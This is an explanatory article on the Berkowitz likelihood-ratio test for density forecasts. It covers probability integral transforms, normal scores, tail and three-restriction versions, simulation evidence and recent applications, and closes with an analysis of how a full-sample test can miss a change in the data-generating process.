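# The Berkowitz test of density forecasts and its extensions for a changing data-generating process

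## Density forecasts and the probability integral transform, up to 1998

A density forecast gives a full probability distribution for a future value, such as tomorrow's return on a portfolio or next year's inflation rate, whereas a point forecast gives a single number. The Berkowitz test, which the econometrician Jeremy Berkowitz published in 2001, checks whether a series of density forecasts agrees with the outcomes that followed. It pools the whole series into one statistic, so forecasts that were right for most of the period and wrong for the rest can pass. This is a serious weakness when the process behind the outcomes changes, for instance when a market turns turbulent but a bank's risk model is still based on calm conditions.

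The test is based on the probability integral transform, an older result in probability theory, and on work from the 1990s that used the transform to judge forecasts.

### Who issues density forecasts

A density forecast for period t can be written as a cumulative distribution function F_t, where F_t(x) is the forecast probability that the outcome will be x or less. Banks produce such forecasts in their risk models. Diebold, Gunther and Tay (1998), in *Evaluating Density Forecasts with Applications to Financial Risk Management*, described financial risk management as entirely a matter of forecasting the distribution of portfolio values and tracking features of it such as value at risk, the loss that a portfolio should exceed only with some small stated probability. Other density forecasts do not come from models. For example, the Survey of Professional Forecasters in the United States has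 recorded forecasters' own probabilities for inflation since 1968.

The best-known public example is the Bank of England's fan chart. From 1993 the Bank had published a central path for inflation with a shaded band around it, whose half-width was the average absolute forecast error of the previous ten years. Inflation would normally have fallen inside that band a little more than half the time. According to Britton, Fisher and Whitley's *The Inflation Report projections* (1998), readers gave the central path too much weight and often mistook the edges of the band for upper and lower limits. In February 1996 the Bank replaced this chart with an explicit probability distribution for each future quarter, a "two-piece" normal, which is a bell curve that can be skewed to one side. The darkest band on the fan chart covers the central 10% of the probability, and each paler pair of bands adds another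 ten points, up to 90%.

The chart's future is now in doubt. In a review of the Bank's forecasting, Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, recommended retiring it. Aikman and Barwell (2026) summarise how the proposal was received. The Bank decided to keep fan charts "for now", with widths based on past errors and no adjustment for judgement (Dhami, Goldby and colleagues, 2025, *Monetary policymaking at the Bank of England in uncertain times*). Its April 2026 report had only scenarios and no central forecast (Taylor, 2026, *Central reservations*).

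### Why a forecast error cannot judge a distribution

A user can evaluate point forecasts by averaging their errors (outcome minus forecast) or squared errors. Suppose two banks both forecast a normal distribution with mean zero for tomorrow's return in per cent, one with a standard deviation of 1 and the other with a standard deviation of 3. If the return is −2, both banks have the same error, but the first assigned a probability of 2.3% to a fall at least that large and the second assigned 25%. One outcome cannot show which forecast was right, because the true distribution is unobserved even after the event. Checking intervals at a single coverage level helps only a little, because a series of 90% intervals may cover the outcomes 90% of the time while the 50% intervals from the same forecasts are badly wrong.

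Another difficulty with scoring forecasts by the losses they cause is that users have different loss functions, so no ranking of two wrong forecasts will suit all of them. Diebold and colleagues gave an example in which the true distribution is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Forecast A has the right mean but a standard deviation of 2, and forecast B has the right standard deviation but a mean of 1. (Their notation leaves open whether the 2 is a variance, but the example works only if it is a standard deviation.) One user has to guess the outcome y and another has to guess y², and each one's loss is the squared error. The first user guesses 0 under A, for an average loss of 1, and 1 under B, for an average loss of 2. The second guesses 4 under A, for an average loss of 11, and 2 under B, for an average loss of 3. The first user therefore prefers A and the second prefers B.

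A correct forecast is at least as good as any other for every user, whatever their loss function, so Diebold and colleagues asked whether forecast distributions were correct instead of ranking them. A forecast distribution is correct if it matches the data-generating process, the true but unknown probability mechanism that produces the outcomes. In the notation of *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007), the outcome in period t is a random draw from a distribution G_t, and the ideal forecaster issues F_t = G_t in every period.

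### The probability integral transform

Nobody can compare F_t with G_t directly. What an evaluator has is the forecast and the outcome, and the probability integral transform (PIT) combines them into one number between 0 and 1:

u_t = F_t(outcome).

The probability integral transform (PIT) of an outcome is the forecast probability of a value no higher than that outcome. A PIT of 0.5 means that the outcome equalled the forecast's median, and a PIT of 0.01 means that the forecast probability of an outcome that low or lower was only 1%.

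If the forecast is correct and continuous, its PIT has a uniform distribution: every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. To see this, let Y be the outcome, F its true (and forecast) distribution function, here taken to be strictly increasing, and u any number between 0 and 1. Then

P(F(Y) ≤ u) = P(Y ≤ F⁻¹(u))
= F(F⁻¹(u)) = u,

and a variable that falls at or below u with probability u is uniform. The idea is old. Gneiting and colleagues trace it back at least to Karl Pearson in 1933.

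The PIT of a normal forecast is Φ((outcome − mean) / standard deviation), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Three normal forecasts of a daily return, in per cent, illustrate this calculation.

| Day | Forecast mean | Forecast standard deviation | Outcome | Standard deviations from the mean | PIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.692 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | −3 | −1.5 | 0.067 |
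| 3 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1 | 0.841 |

On the second day the forecaster expected a more volatile market and doubled the standard deviation from 1 to 2. If it had stayed at 1, the 3% fall would have been three standard deviations below the mean, with a PIT of 0.0013.

### Independence, and forecasts that keep up with change

When one-step-ahead density forecasts are correct, their PITs are independent of one another as well as uniform. This result goes back to a three-page note by the statistician Murray Rosenblatt, *Remarks on a Multivariate Transformation* (1952). Rosenblatt took several random variables that may depend on one another in any way. He transformed the first by its own distribution function, the second by its conditional distribution function given the first, the third by its conditional distribution function given the first two, and so on. The transformed values are uniform and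 independent. For a time series, the variables are the successive outcomes, and the conditional distributions are the forecasts that a correct forecaster would issue one step ahead.

If F_t is correct, u_t is uniform conditional on everything that happened before period t, whatever that past was. The earlier PITs are part of that past, so they do not help predict u_t.

This argument does not require F_t to resemble F_{t−1}. The mean, variance and shape may change every period, and the PITs are still independent and uniform as long as each forecast matches the distribution of its own period. Diebold, Gunther and Tay (1997) emphasized in *Evaluating Density Forecasts*, the working-paper version of their article, that the familiar result about independent draws from one fixed distribution also holds for draws from distributions that vary over time and depend on the past. A changing data-generating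 process is therefore a problem only when the forecasts do not follow the change.

The result requires one-step-ahead forecasts, because PITs from overlapping forecasts at longer horizons are generally dependent. It also does not account for errors in estimated parameters.

The PIT also suits the "prequential" approach (the word joins "predictive" and "sequential") of the statistician Philip Dawid. In this approach, an evaluator should judge a forecasting system only by the forecasts it issued and the outcomes that followed, not by the theory behind it or how it might have behaved on other data. Gneiting and colleagues credit Dawid's *Present Position and Potential Developments* (1984) with both this principle and the proposal to use PITs to apply it. In later lecture slides, *Fundamentals of Prequential Analysis*, Dawid stressed that the PITs of correct forecasts are independent and uniform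 whatever the generating distribution is, so a test can be run without knowing that distribution.

Calibration is the agreement between forecast distributions and outcomes. For one-step forecasts, it means here that the PITs are uniform and independent. Tests of uniformity are still used. Aikman, Bidder and colleagues (2025) applied them to the Bank of England's fan charts in *Forecasting Macroeconomic Risks in the UK*, and found that the charts for inflation were relatively well calibrated and those for GDP growth less so.

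### Reading the histogram

A histogram of the PITs should be flat, apart from sampling noise. If it isn't, its shape indicates how the forecast is wrong. If the true density is g and the forecast density is f, the density of the PIT at u is g(x)/f(x), where x = F⁻¹(u), so the histogram is high where outcomes are more common than forecast.

Suppose a forecaster always issues the standard normal. If the true standard deviation is 2, the forecasts are too narrow and too many outcomes land in their tails. About 52% of the PITs then fall below 0.1 or above 0.9, compared with 20% for a correct forecaster, and the histogram is U-shaped. If the true standard deviation is 0.5, the forecasts are too wide, only about 1% of the PITs fall in those ranges, and the histogram is humped in the middle. An error in the mean tilts the histogram. With a true mean of 0.5 and a true standard deviation of 1, 22%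 of the PITs lie above 0.9 and 4% below 0.1, so the histogram slopes up to the right. It slopes down to the right when the forecasts are too high.

These readings are tentative. Gneiting and colleagues say only that a U shape "often" corresponds to forecasts that are too narrow, and a mixture of forecasts biased in opposite directions can look much the same. A flat histogram is even weaker evidence that forecasts are correct. In their simulation of 10,000 outcomes, only one of four forecasters issued the true distribution each time, but all four histograms were essentially flat. A histogram also cannot reveal dependence between one period and the next, because reordering the PITs in time leaves it unchanged.

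### What Diebold, Gunther and Tay did

Tests of uniformity existed long before 1998. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, for instance, uses the largest gap between the observed distribution function of the PITs and that of the uniform. Diebold and colleagues thought such tests had little practical value on their own because they are "not constructive", meaning that a rejection gives no guidance about what is wrong with the forecasts. They preferred to plot a histogram of the PITs, with a 95% confidence interval for the height of each bin, and correlograms, which show the correlation between values against the number of periods separating them. They drew correlograms for the PITs' deviations from their mean and for the second, third and fourth powers of those deviations. Correlation in the deviations suggests that the forecasts miss movements in the variable's mean, while correlation in the squares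 suggests that they miss movements in its volatility.

They tried the method first on simulated data, where they knew the answer. The data were 8,000 observations from a GARCH process with fat tails. In a GARCH model the variance of each period depends on the previous period's squared value and variance, so that calm and turbulent spells cluster. The first 4,000 observations served for estimation and the rest for evaluation, with four forecasts in turn:

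- A standard normal in every period gave a "butterfly" histogram, with a bump in the middle and a wing at each end, because the outcomes had a sharper peak and fatter tails than the forecast. The correlogram of the squares showed strong dependence.
- The overall distribution of the first 4,000 observations, frozen and reissued every period, gave an almost perfect histogram. The correlograms still showed the missed changes in volatility.
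- A GARCH model with normal tails removed the dependence and left a slight butterfly.
- A GARCH model of the correct form passed on both counts.

The frozen forecast is the most instructive case for a changing process. It was too wide in calm spells and too narrow in turbulent ones. Over 4,000 periods, these two errors cancelled out in the histogram, and they were visible only in the graph that kept the PITs in time order.

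For real data, Diebold and colleagues used daily returns on the S&P 500 share index, including dividends, from July 1962 to December 1995. They estimated their models on the 4,133 days to the end of 1978, then held the parameters fixed and evaluated forecasts for the 4,298 days from January 1979 on. Standard normal forecasts again produced a butterfly-shaped histogram and strong dependence in the squares. With a normal GARCH model that included a term for correlation between one day's return and the next, the correlograms showed no sign of missed volatility, and the histogram had only a slight butterfly shape. Replacing the normal with the fatter-tailed Student's t distribution improved the histogram a little further.

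This is good evidence that a GARCH model captured most of the movement in volatility on average over seventeen years, but weaker evidence about any one year, because each graph pooled all 4,298 days. The article suggested, but did not try, monitoring forecasts in real time with a CUSUM, a running total of deviations that raises an alarm when it drifts too far. It noted that the known distribution of PITs from correct forecasts would make the alarm limits trivial to calculate.

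### From graphs to tests

Graphs work well with thousands of daily returns. With 4,298 PITs in twenty bins, correct forecasts put about 215 in each bin, and 95% of the time a given bin will hold between roughly 187 and 243. With only 100 PITs in ten bins, the expected count is 10 and anything from 4 to 16 is unremarkable, so a histogram can look lopsided by chance or hide a real fault. A quarterly inflation forecast takes twenty-five years to produce 100 PITs. People can also disagree about whether a slight butterfly shape matters, which is awkward for a bank or regulator that must decide whether to keep a model.

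A formal test replaces that judgement with a rule. The null hypothesis, which is the claim being tested, is that the forecasts are correct, so that the PITs are independent and uniform. The test computes one statistic from the data and rejects the null hypothesis when the statistic passes a critical value. Size is the probability that the test rejects correct forecasts, commonly set at 5%, and power is the probability that it rejects wrong ones, which depends on how they are wrong.

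The 1997 working paper mentioned a simple test of this kind. If m PITs are independent and uniform, then −2 times the sum of their natural logarithms follows a chi-squared distribution with 2m degrees of freedom. For the three PITs in the table, the statistic is 6.5, which is below the 5% critical value of 12.6 with six degrees of freedom, so the test does not reject the forecasts. If the standard deviation is left at 1 on the second day, the statistic rises to 14.3 and the test rejects them. The test has power against unexpectedly low outcomes but hardly any against unexpectedly high ones, because PITs close to 1 add almost nothing to the sum. If the market had risen by 3% that day instead of falling, for example, the PIT would have been 0.9987.

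The designer of a likelihood-ratio test can choose which errors to look for. A model's likelihood is the probability density it assigns to the observed data. The test fits a flexible model that contains the null hypothesis as a special case, and its statistic is twice the difference between that model's log-likelihood and the log-likelihood under the null. In large samples, if the null is true, the statistic approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom for each parameter that the null fixes. The 5% critical value is 5.99 for two fixed parameters and 7.81 for three. The fitted parameters also show in which direction the forecasts went wrong, which at least partly answers the complaint that formal tests are not constructive. Berkowitz built a test of this type on PITs converted to normal variables.

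## Berkowitz's likelihood-ratio test, 1998 to 2001

Berkowitz developed the test in the Federal Reserve Board's trading risk analysis group. A first draft dates from May 1998, and *Evaluating the Forecasts of Risk Models* (Berkowitz, 1999) presented a revised version with simulations. In the article *Testing Density Forecasts, With Applications to Risk Management*, Berkowitz (2001) wrote that existing methods tend to have low power in samples of the usual size, and offered a test that is powerful with as few as 100 observations.

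### The trouble with counting breaches

Berkowitz's test grew out of a problem in bank supervision. In 1997 an amendment to the Basel Accord, the international agreement on bank capital, let banks use their own value-at-risk estimates to set the capital for their trading business. Supervisors checked these estimates by counting breaches, days when the loss exceeded the value at risk.

At the accord's 99% level, a correct model has one breach in 100 days on average, so a year or two of data contains only a handful. The Basel Committee nevertheless based its rule on a single year of 250 trading days, accepting up to four breaches and imposing penalties from the fifth. If breaches are independent, a bank with a correct model has five or more in a year about 11% of the time. A bank whose losses exceed the limit on 2% of days, twice the stated rate, has five or more only 56% of the time.

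The economist Paul Kupiec had already argued that verifying a value-at-risk model takes a very large data set. Peter Christoffersen had proposed also checking that breaches do not cluster in time, but this needs at least several hundred observations. Data were even scarcer for models of credit risk, the risk that borrowers fail to pay, because the forecasts typically covered a whole year and most banks had not used such models for long.

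A count of breaches also discards most of the data, because a loss just beyond the limit counts the same as one three times as large. Berkowitz therefore proposed that supervisors collect the whole forecast distribution, arguing that this would not be burdensome because the banks' models generally produced many points of it already.

The existing tests of whole distributions also had problems. Crnkovic and Drachman used Kuiper's statistic, which is related to the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, and said that it needs about 1,000 observations. The CUSUM that Diebold and colleagues suggested checks whether the PITs average 0.5. Berkowitz proved that their average is 0.5 whenever the outcomes and the forecasts are symmetric about the same centre, even if the forecasts have the wrong spread or tails.

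Berkowitz said the CUSUM has zero power in such cases, which is a slight overstatement. If the outcomes are normal with twice the forecast standard deviation, the PITs still average 0.5 but vary more than uniform ones, so a 5% test of their average rejects about 14% of the time. But more data does not raise that rate.

### Normal scores

Berkowitz's modification was to pass each PIT through the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The result is the normal score:

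z_t = Φ⁻¹(u_t).

If the PIT is uniform, the score is standard normal, because for any number a,

P(z_t ≤ a) = P(u_t ≤ Φ(a)) = Φ(a).

Each score depends only on its own PIT, so independent PITs give independent scores. If the one-step forecasts are correct, the scores are therefore independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, whatever the shape of the forecast densities and however often that shape changes.

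For a normal forecast, the score is the outcome minus the forecast mean, divided by the forecast standard deviation. For any other forecast, the score is the PIT converted to standard deviations of a normal distribution. A PIT of 0.01, for example, always becomes −2.33.

The transformation neither adds nor removes information, since every PIT corresponds to exactly one score. It is convenient because the normal distribution has a mean and a variance to estimate, whereas the uniform distribution on the interval from 0 to 1 has no parameters, and because there is a standard likelihood for normal series whose values are correlated over time. The transformation also spreads out the tails. PITs of 0.01 and 0.001 are only 0.009 apart, but their scores are −2.33 and −3.09.

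Errors in the forecasts carry over to the scores in a simple way. The density of the score is

φ(z) × g(x)/f(x),

where φ is the standard normal density and g(x)/f(x) is the ratio of true to forecast density that also sets the height of the PIT histogram. If extreme outcomes are more common than forecast, extreme scores are more common than under the standard normal, so fat tails in the data remain fat tails in the scores.

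The same formula connects the test to scoring rules. The logarithm of the ratio, ln g(x) − ln f(x), is the difference between the log scores of the true density and the forecast density at the outcome. Its expected value is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far a forecast distribution is from the true one. Wu and Griffin (2026), in *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions*, credit Berkowitz with showing that this identity holds for normal scores, and base their method for correcting forecasts on the equivalent result for PITs.

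### The alternative model

As the flexible model for the likelihood-ratio test, Berkowitz chose a first-order autoregression, in which each score depends on the one before:

z_t − μ = ρ(z_{t−1} − μ) + ε_t.

Here μ is the mean of the scores, ρ is the correlation between neighbouring scores, and ε_t is an independent normal error with mean 0 and variance σ². The forecasts are correct only if μ = 0, σ² = 1 and ρ = 0.

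Each parameter corresponds to a fault in the forecasts. A positive μ means that outcomes were higher than forecast on average, and a positive ρ means that errors in one direction tended to persist. When ρ is zero, a σ² above 1 means that the forecasts were too narrow, and a σ² below 1 means that they were too wide. When ρ is not zero, the variance of the scores is σ²/(1 − ρ²), so σ² alone does not measure their spread.

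For K forecasts, the log-likelihood is

L(μ, σ², ρ) = −(K/2) ln(2π) − (K/2) ln σ² + ½ ln(1 − ρ²) − S/(2σ²),

where

S = (1 − ρ²)(z₁ − μ)² + Σ [z_t − μ − ρ(z_{t−1} − μ)]²,

and the sum runs from t = 2 to K. The first score has a separate term because it has no predecessor in the data. (In the likelihood printed in the 1999 draft, μ stands for the intercept, which is the mean times 1 − ρ. This does not affect the test, because both are zero under the null hypothesis.)

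### Three versions of the statistic

Three values of the log-likelihood are enough to compute all the standard versions of the test. L₀ is the log-likelihood under the null hypothesis, with μ = 0, σ² = 1 and ρ = 0. L₁ is its maximum over μ and σ² with ρ = 0. L₂ is its maximum over all three parameters.

| Version | Statistic | Degrees of freedom | 5% critical value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | 2(L₂ − L₁) | 1 | 3.84 |
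| Two-restriction (mean and variance) | 2(L₁ − L₀) | 2 | 5.99 |
| Three-restriction (mean, variance and autocorrelation) | 2(L₂ − L₀) | 3 | 7.81 |

The 1999 draft defines the independence test and the three-restriction test. Dropping ρ from the model gives the two-restriction version. The three-restriction statistic is the sum of the other two, so an evaluator who rejects a set of forecasts can see how much of the evidence comes from dependence between periods and how much from the mean and variance.

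The two-restriction statistic has a closed form. With ρ = 0, the log-likelihood reduces to

L(μ, σ²) = −(K/2) ln(2π) − (K/2) ln σ² − Σ(z_t − μ)²/(2σ²).

It is highest when μ equals the average score, μ̂, and σ² equals the average squared deviation from it, σ̂² (dividing by K, not K − 1). At those values the last term is exactly K/2, so

L₁ = −(K/2) ln(2π) − (K/2) ln σ̂² − K/2.

Under the null hypothesis, the last term is half the sum of the squared scores. The average squared score equals μ̂² + σ̂², which gives

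L₀ = −(K/2) ln(2π) − (K/2)(μ̂² + σ̂²).

Subtracting L₀ from L₁ and doubling the difference gives the two-restriction statistic:

2(L₁ − L₀) = K(μ̂² + σ̂² − 1 − ln σ̂²).

The term μ̂² measures bias. The rest of the bracket, σ̂² − 1 − ln σ̂², is zero when the fitted variance is 1 and positive otherwise. Half of the whole bracket is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the fitted normal distribution from the standard normal, so the statistic is 2K times that divergence.

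With 100 forecasts, if the scores have a variance of 1, the test rejects at the 5% level when their average is more than 0.245 from zero. If their average is zero, it rejects when their standard deviation is above 1.18 or below 0.83. For normal forecasts, these limits correspond to forecast standard deviations that are about 15% too small or 20% too large.

### A worked example

Suppose a forecaster has issued ten density forecasts with the following invented results.

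| Period | PIT | Normal score | Squared score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.933 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 0.655 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.055 | −1.6 | 2.56 |
| 4 | 0.008 | −2.4 | 5.76 |
| 5 | 0.758 | 0.7 | 0.49 |
| 6 | 0.986 | 2.2 | 4.84 |
| 7 | 0.382 | −0.3 | 0.09 |
| 8 | 0.029 | −1.9 | 3.61 |
| 9 | 0.864 | 1.1 | 1.21 |
| 10 | 0.242 | −0.7 | 0.49 |

The scores sum to −1.0, so μ̂ = −0.1. The squared scores sum to 21.46, an average of 2.146, and subtracting μ̂² = 0.01 leaves σ̂² = 2.136. The logarithm of 2.136 is 0.759. The statistic is therefore

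10 × (0.01 + 2.136 − 1 − 0.759) = 3.87.

The statistic is below 5.99, so the test does not reject the forecasts, even though the scores have a standard deviation of 1.46 instead of 1. By the chi-squared approximation, which is rough for so few observations, correct forecasts produce a statistic at least this large about 14% of the time. Twenty scores with the same mean and variance would give 7.74, so the test would reject the forecasts.

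Unlike this calculation, the estimate of ρ depends on the order of the scores. In the order shown, neighbouring scores are almost uncorrelated, so the independence statistic is about 0.01. The three-restriction statistic is 3.88.

If the same ten scores had arrived in the order 0.7, 1.5, 2.2, 1.1, 0.4, −0.3, −1.6, −2.4, −1.9, −0.7, the outcomes would have been above the forecast medians for five periods and then below them for five. The two-restriction statistic would still have been 3.87, but the estimate of ρ would have been about 0.78 and the independence statistic 10.3. The three-restriction statistic would have been 14.2, well above its critical value of 7.81.

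### The tail test

Risk managers care more about large losses than about the middle of the distribution. A model can give the right 99% loss limit and still be badly wrong about the size of the losses that exceed it. Berkowitz therefore added a version of the test that uses the sizes of the scores only in the tail, below a cut-off c. For the lowest 5% of the forecast distribution, c is −1.645.

The 1999 draft uses the likelihood of a truncated normal distribution, which leaves out every score above the cut-off. Each remaining score contributes

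ln φ((z_t − μ)/σ) − ln σ − ln Φ((c − μ)/σ).

The last term is there because the density must integrate to 1 over the tail alone.

The tail test that later authors and software attribute to the 2001 article uses a censored likelihood instead. Ghalanos, in *BerkowitzTest*, the documentation of a function for the statistical language R, describes it this way and cites the article. So do Lacava and Santucci de Magistris (2026), in *Illiquidity at Risk*. Under censoring, each score in the tail contributes ln φ((z_t − μ)/σ) − ln σ, and each score outside it contributes

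ln[1 − Φ((c − μ)/σ)],

the log-probability of landing outside the tail. The evaluator keeps the number of ordinary days but ignores what happened on them.

Unlike the censored likelihood, the truncated likelihood contains no information about how often outcomes fall in the tail. If 250 forecasts are correct, about 12 or 13 scores should lie below −1.645. Suppose that 30 do, but that their values are distributed like the tail of a standard normal. The excess of tail outcomes is then evidence against the forecasts under the censored likelihood but not under the truncated one.

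*Spectral backtests of forecast distributions with application to risk management* (Gordy and McNeil, 2017) describes Berkowitz's test as fitting a truncated normal distribution, but its formula uses censoring, since all observations outside the tail stay in the sample with the value zero.

The draft compares the tail statistic with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, although the null hypothesis fixes only two parameters of the truncated likelihood, the mean and the variance. Lacava and Santucci de Magistris use two degrees of freedom, one for each parameter.

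### How the test performed in simulations

Berkowitz compared the test with breach-based methods on simulated option portfolios. In the first experiment, a stock started at $40 and followed a lognormal diffusion (the logarithm of the price moves as a continuous random walk) with a drift of 12% and a volatility of 10%. The portfolio held call options, which give the right to buy the stock at a fixed price, here $44. The forecaster had to predict the distribution of the next change in the portfolio's value. The Black–Scholes formula values the options exactly in this setting.

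Two common approximations served as wrong models. The delta approximation treats the option's value as a straight-line function of the stock price, and the delta-gamma approximation adds a term for curvature. In a second experiment, the stock's volatility varied randomly around a long-run average of 10%, following a model by Steven Heston, so forecasts that assumed the constant volatility of Black–Scholes were also wrong.

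The samples had 50, 100, 150, 200 or 250 observations, always within the same six months. The draft gives the number of simulation runs as 1,000, but every rejection rate in its main tables is a multiple of 0.002, which is what 500 runs would produce. The table below shows the percentage of runs in which each test rejected the forecasts at a nominal 5% level. "Breach count" is the test Kupiec had studied, and the percentages beside it and Christoffersen's test are the value-at-risk levels.

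| Forecasts | Observations | Breach count, 95% | Breach count, 99% | Christoffersen, 95% | Christoffersen, 99% | Three-restriction test | Tail test, lowest 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 4.4 | 1.2 | 6.6 | 4.0 |
| Correct | 250 | 2.2 | 0.0 | 5.2 | 0.6 | 9.6 | 4.0 |
| Delta approximation | 100 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 88.4 | 90.0 |
| Delta approximation | 250 | 4.2 | 0.0 | 5.8 | 0.0 | 92.4 | 91.0 |
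| Delta-gamma approximation | 100 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.6 | 0.4 | 48.8 | 59.0 |
| Delta-gamma approximation | 250 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 6.6 | 0.0 | 54.4 | 54.6 |
| Black–Scholes when volatility varies | 100 | 15.6 | 2.4 | 20.4 | 3.6 | 28.4 | 20.2 |
| Black–Scholes when volatility varies | 250 | 26.4 | 5.6 | 29.8 | 7.0 | 46.2 | 38.4 |

The results for the delta approximation are the main support for the claim that 100 observations are enough. The three-restriction test rejected the approximation 88% of the time, while every breach-based test rejected it less than 1% of the time. This comparison is somewhat biased in favor of the three-restriction test, which also rejected correct forecasts too often, but an excess of a few percentage points cannot account for a gap of almost 90. Across the five sample lengths in the first experiment, the three-restriction test rejected correct forecasts between 6.6% and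 11% of the time, while the breach-count tests rejected them less often than the nominal 5%.

Excess rejections also occur outside Berkowitz's experiment. Gordy and McNeil simulated likelihood-ratio tests on the tail of the distribution alongside score tests, which use the slope of the likelihood at the null hypothesis and so do not require fitting the alternative. Both types of test had similar power with 250 and 750 observations, but the likelihood-ratio tests were further from their nominal size.

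The simulated samples all cover six months, so a sample of 250 observations has about two a day, while a sample of 50 has one every two or three days. Stock prices move less over shorter intervals, so the approximations are more accurate in the larger samples. This probably explains why the tail test's power against the delta-gamma approximation fell from 63% with 50 observations to 55% with 250.

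The test was much weaker when the forecasts missed a change in volatility, partly because its alternative model has no term for changes in variance. It rejected the Black–Scholes forecasts only 28% of the time with 100 observations and 46% with 250, so a bank with such a model would have been more likely to pass than fail. The breach-based tests still did worse, with the best reaching 30%. The tail test rejected the forecasts 38% of the time, less often than the test of the whole distribution, because it discards the information in the middle.

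An evaluator can increase the test's power by accepting more false alarms. In one of the draft's examples with 100 observations, raising the significance level from 5% to 10% increased the power of the three-restriction test from 60% to 70%.

### Finding the source of a rejection

A bank's risk model usually has two parts. One is a set of assumptions about how market factors such as share prices and interest rates will move, and the other is a pricing model that converts those movements into changes in the portfolio's value. A rejection does not show which part is wrong, so Berkowitz proposed a second test for the assumptions about market factors.

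The evaluator feeds the historical movements of the factors into the bank's own pricing model and treats the resulting portfolio values as the outcomes, leaving the forecasts unchanged. If the assumptions about the factors are correct, these artificial outcomes have exactly the forecast distribution, even if the pricing model is wrong, because the same pricing model produced both. Their normal scores are then independent and standard normal, and the usual statistic applies. If the full model fails its test but the factor assumptions pass this one, the pricing model is wrong. If both fail, the bank must improve its assumptions about the factors before it can use the results to judge the pricing model.

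In the simulations, this second test rejected correct factor assumptions between 3.8% and 6.8% of the time, close to the nominal 5%, but its power was low. With varying volatility, 250 observations and the delta approximation, both the factor assumptions and the pricing model were wrong. The main test rejected the full model 95% of the time, but the second test rejected the factor assumptions only 22% of the time, so an evaluator using both tests would usually have blamed the pricing model alone.

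### Use in 2025 and 2026

Supervisors now have the data that Berkowitz wanted. According to Gordy and McNeil, US banks used to report only their breaches of the 99% limit. Since 2013 they have had to report, for each trading day, the probability that the previous day's forecast distribution assigned to the realised profit or loss, which amounts to the PIT. Software for the test is freely available. Ghalanos's function lets the user include more than one lag in the autoregression, and each lag accounts for one degree of freedom. It also reports the Jarque–Bera test of normality, since the Berkowitz statistic does not check the shape of the scores.

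Researchers still use the test to choose between risk models. Lacava and Santucci de Magistris applied the tail version to forecasts of market illiquidity, which they measured as the ratio of a day's price volatility to its trading volume. The risk is in the upper tail, where trading becomes expensive. For the S&P 500 from January 2005 to October 2021, the test rejected all seven models without a term for sudden jumps in illiquidity, at each of three cut-offs. Five of the six models with a jump term passed at the 1% cut-off.

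The jump models did worse when forecasting the last six years of the period with parameters estimated on earlier data, and the test rejected all six models at every cut-off. Lacava and Santucci de Magistris suspected that abrupt price moves after major news were inflating their measure of illiquidity. They switched to a measure of volatility that excludes such moves, and the out-of-sample forecasts then passed in 15 of the 18 combinations of model and cut-off.

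Very large samples create the opposite of Berkowitz's original problem, because the test can reject forecasts for errors that few users would notice. Wang and Rachev (2025), in *Neural Lévy SDE for State-Dependent Risk and Density Forecasting*, tested forecasts of daily returns on US shares from a neural network that models jumps and from five simpler models. They reported separate p-values for the mean, the variance and serial dependence. With 143,016 observations, all six models failed, including the neural model, which ranked first for average accuracy. By the closed form, a sample of that size can reject forecasts whose average score is only 0.0065 from zero. The observations also cover many shares on the same days, and shares tend to move together, so the sample contains less independent information than its size suggests.

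Wu and Griffin used the test to judge whether a correction had worked. They took a weighted average of four models' density forecasts of US inflation, using quarterly data from 1961 to 2014, and reshaped each forecast with a curve learned from earlier PITs. The weights depended on the models' past performance, with twelve settings for how quickly to discount it. The three-restriction test rejected the original forecasts at all twelve settings, but they passed at all twelve after correction by any of six methods.

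Wu and Griffin also applied the Ljung–Box test to the same forecasts. This test checks the correlation of the PITs with their values one to four quarters earlier, and it rejected every forecast at every setting, corrected or not. Wu and Griffin suggest that the results may differ because the two tests are sensitive to different kinds of dependence, as the Berkowitz statistic covers only the correlation between neighbouring scores.

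## Why a full-sample test can miss a change, as understood by 2007

The Berkowitz statistic depends only on the mean of the scores, their variance and the correlation between neighbouring scores, each of which is an average over the whole evaluation period. The forecasts will usually pass the test if the mean is near 0, the variance near 1 and the correlation near 0, however bad the forecasts were in any particular month.

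### Three averages

The closed form of the two-restriction statistic, K(μ̂² + σ̂² − 1 − ln σ̂²), contains only the sample mean and variance. The three-restriction version adds one more number. Let r be the correlation between neighbouring scores over the whole sample. The fitted autoregression explains a share r² of the variance, so its errors have a variance of about σ̂²(1 − r²), and its maximum log-likelihood is approximately

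L₂ ≈ −(K/2) ln(2π) − (K/2) ln[σ̂²(1 − r²)] − K/2.

This ignores the separate treatment of the first score, which matters little in long samples. Subtracting L₁ and doubling gives −K ln(1 − r²) for the independence statistic, so the three-restriction statistic is approximately

K[μ̂² + σ̂² − 1 − ln σ̂² − ln(1 − r²)].

Reversing the order of the scores changes neither version of the statistic, because adjacent scores stay adjacent. The test therefore gives the same result for a model that worked for four years and then broke down as for one that started badly and then worked for four years.

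In the examples below, the scores are independent and normal within each part of a sample. The examples put the true mean, variance and correlation of the scores into these formulas and leave out sampling noise. In real samples, noise alone makes the statistic for correct forecasts average about 2 with two restrictions and about 3 with three.

### Errors that cancel

Suppose a forecaster's distributions are too wide in the first half of the sample, giving the scores a variance of 0.5, and too narrow in the second half, giving them a variance of 1.5. If the forecasts are normal, their standard deviation is 41% too large in the first half and 18% too small in the second. The scores have a mean of 0 throughout and are uncorrelated. Their variance over the whole sample is 1, so both versions of the statistic are 0, whatever the number of forecasts.

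The test would detect the fault in either half of the sample alone. With K = 250, the two-restriction statistic is 125 × (0.5 − 1 − ln 0.5) = 24.1 for the first 125 forecasts and 11.8 for the last 125, both above the critical value of 5.99.

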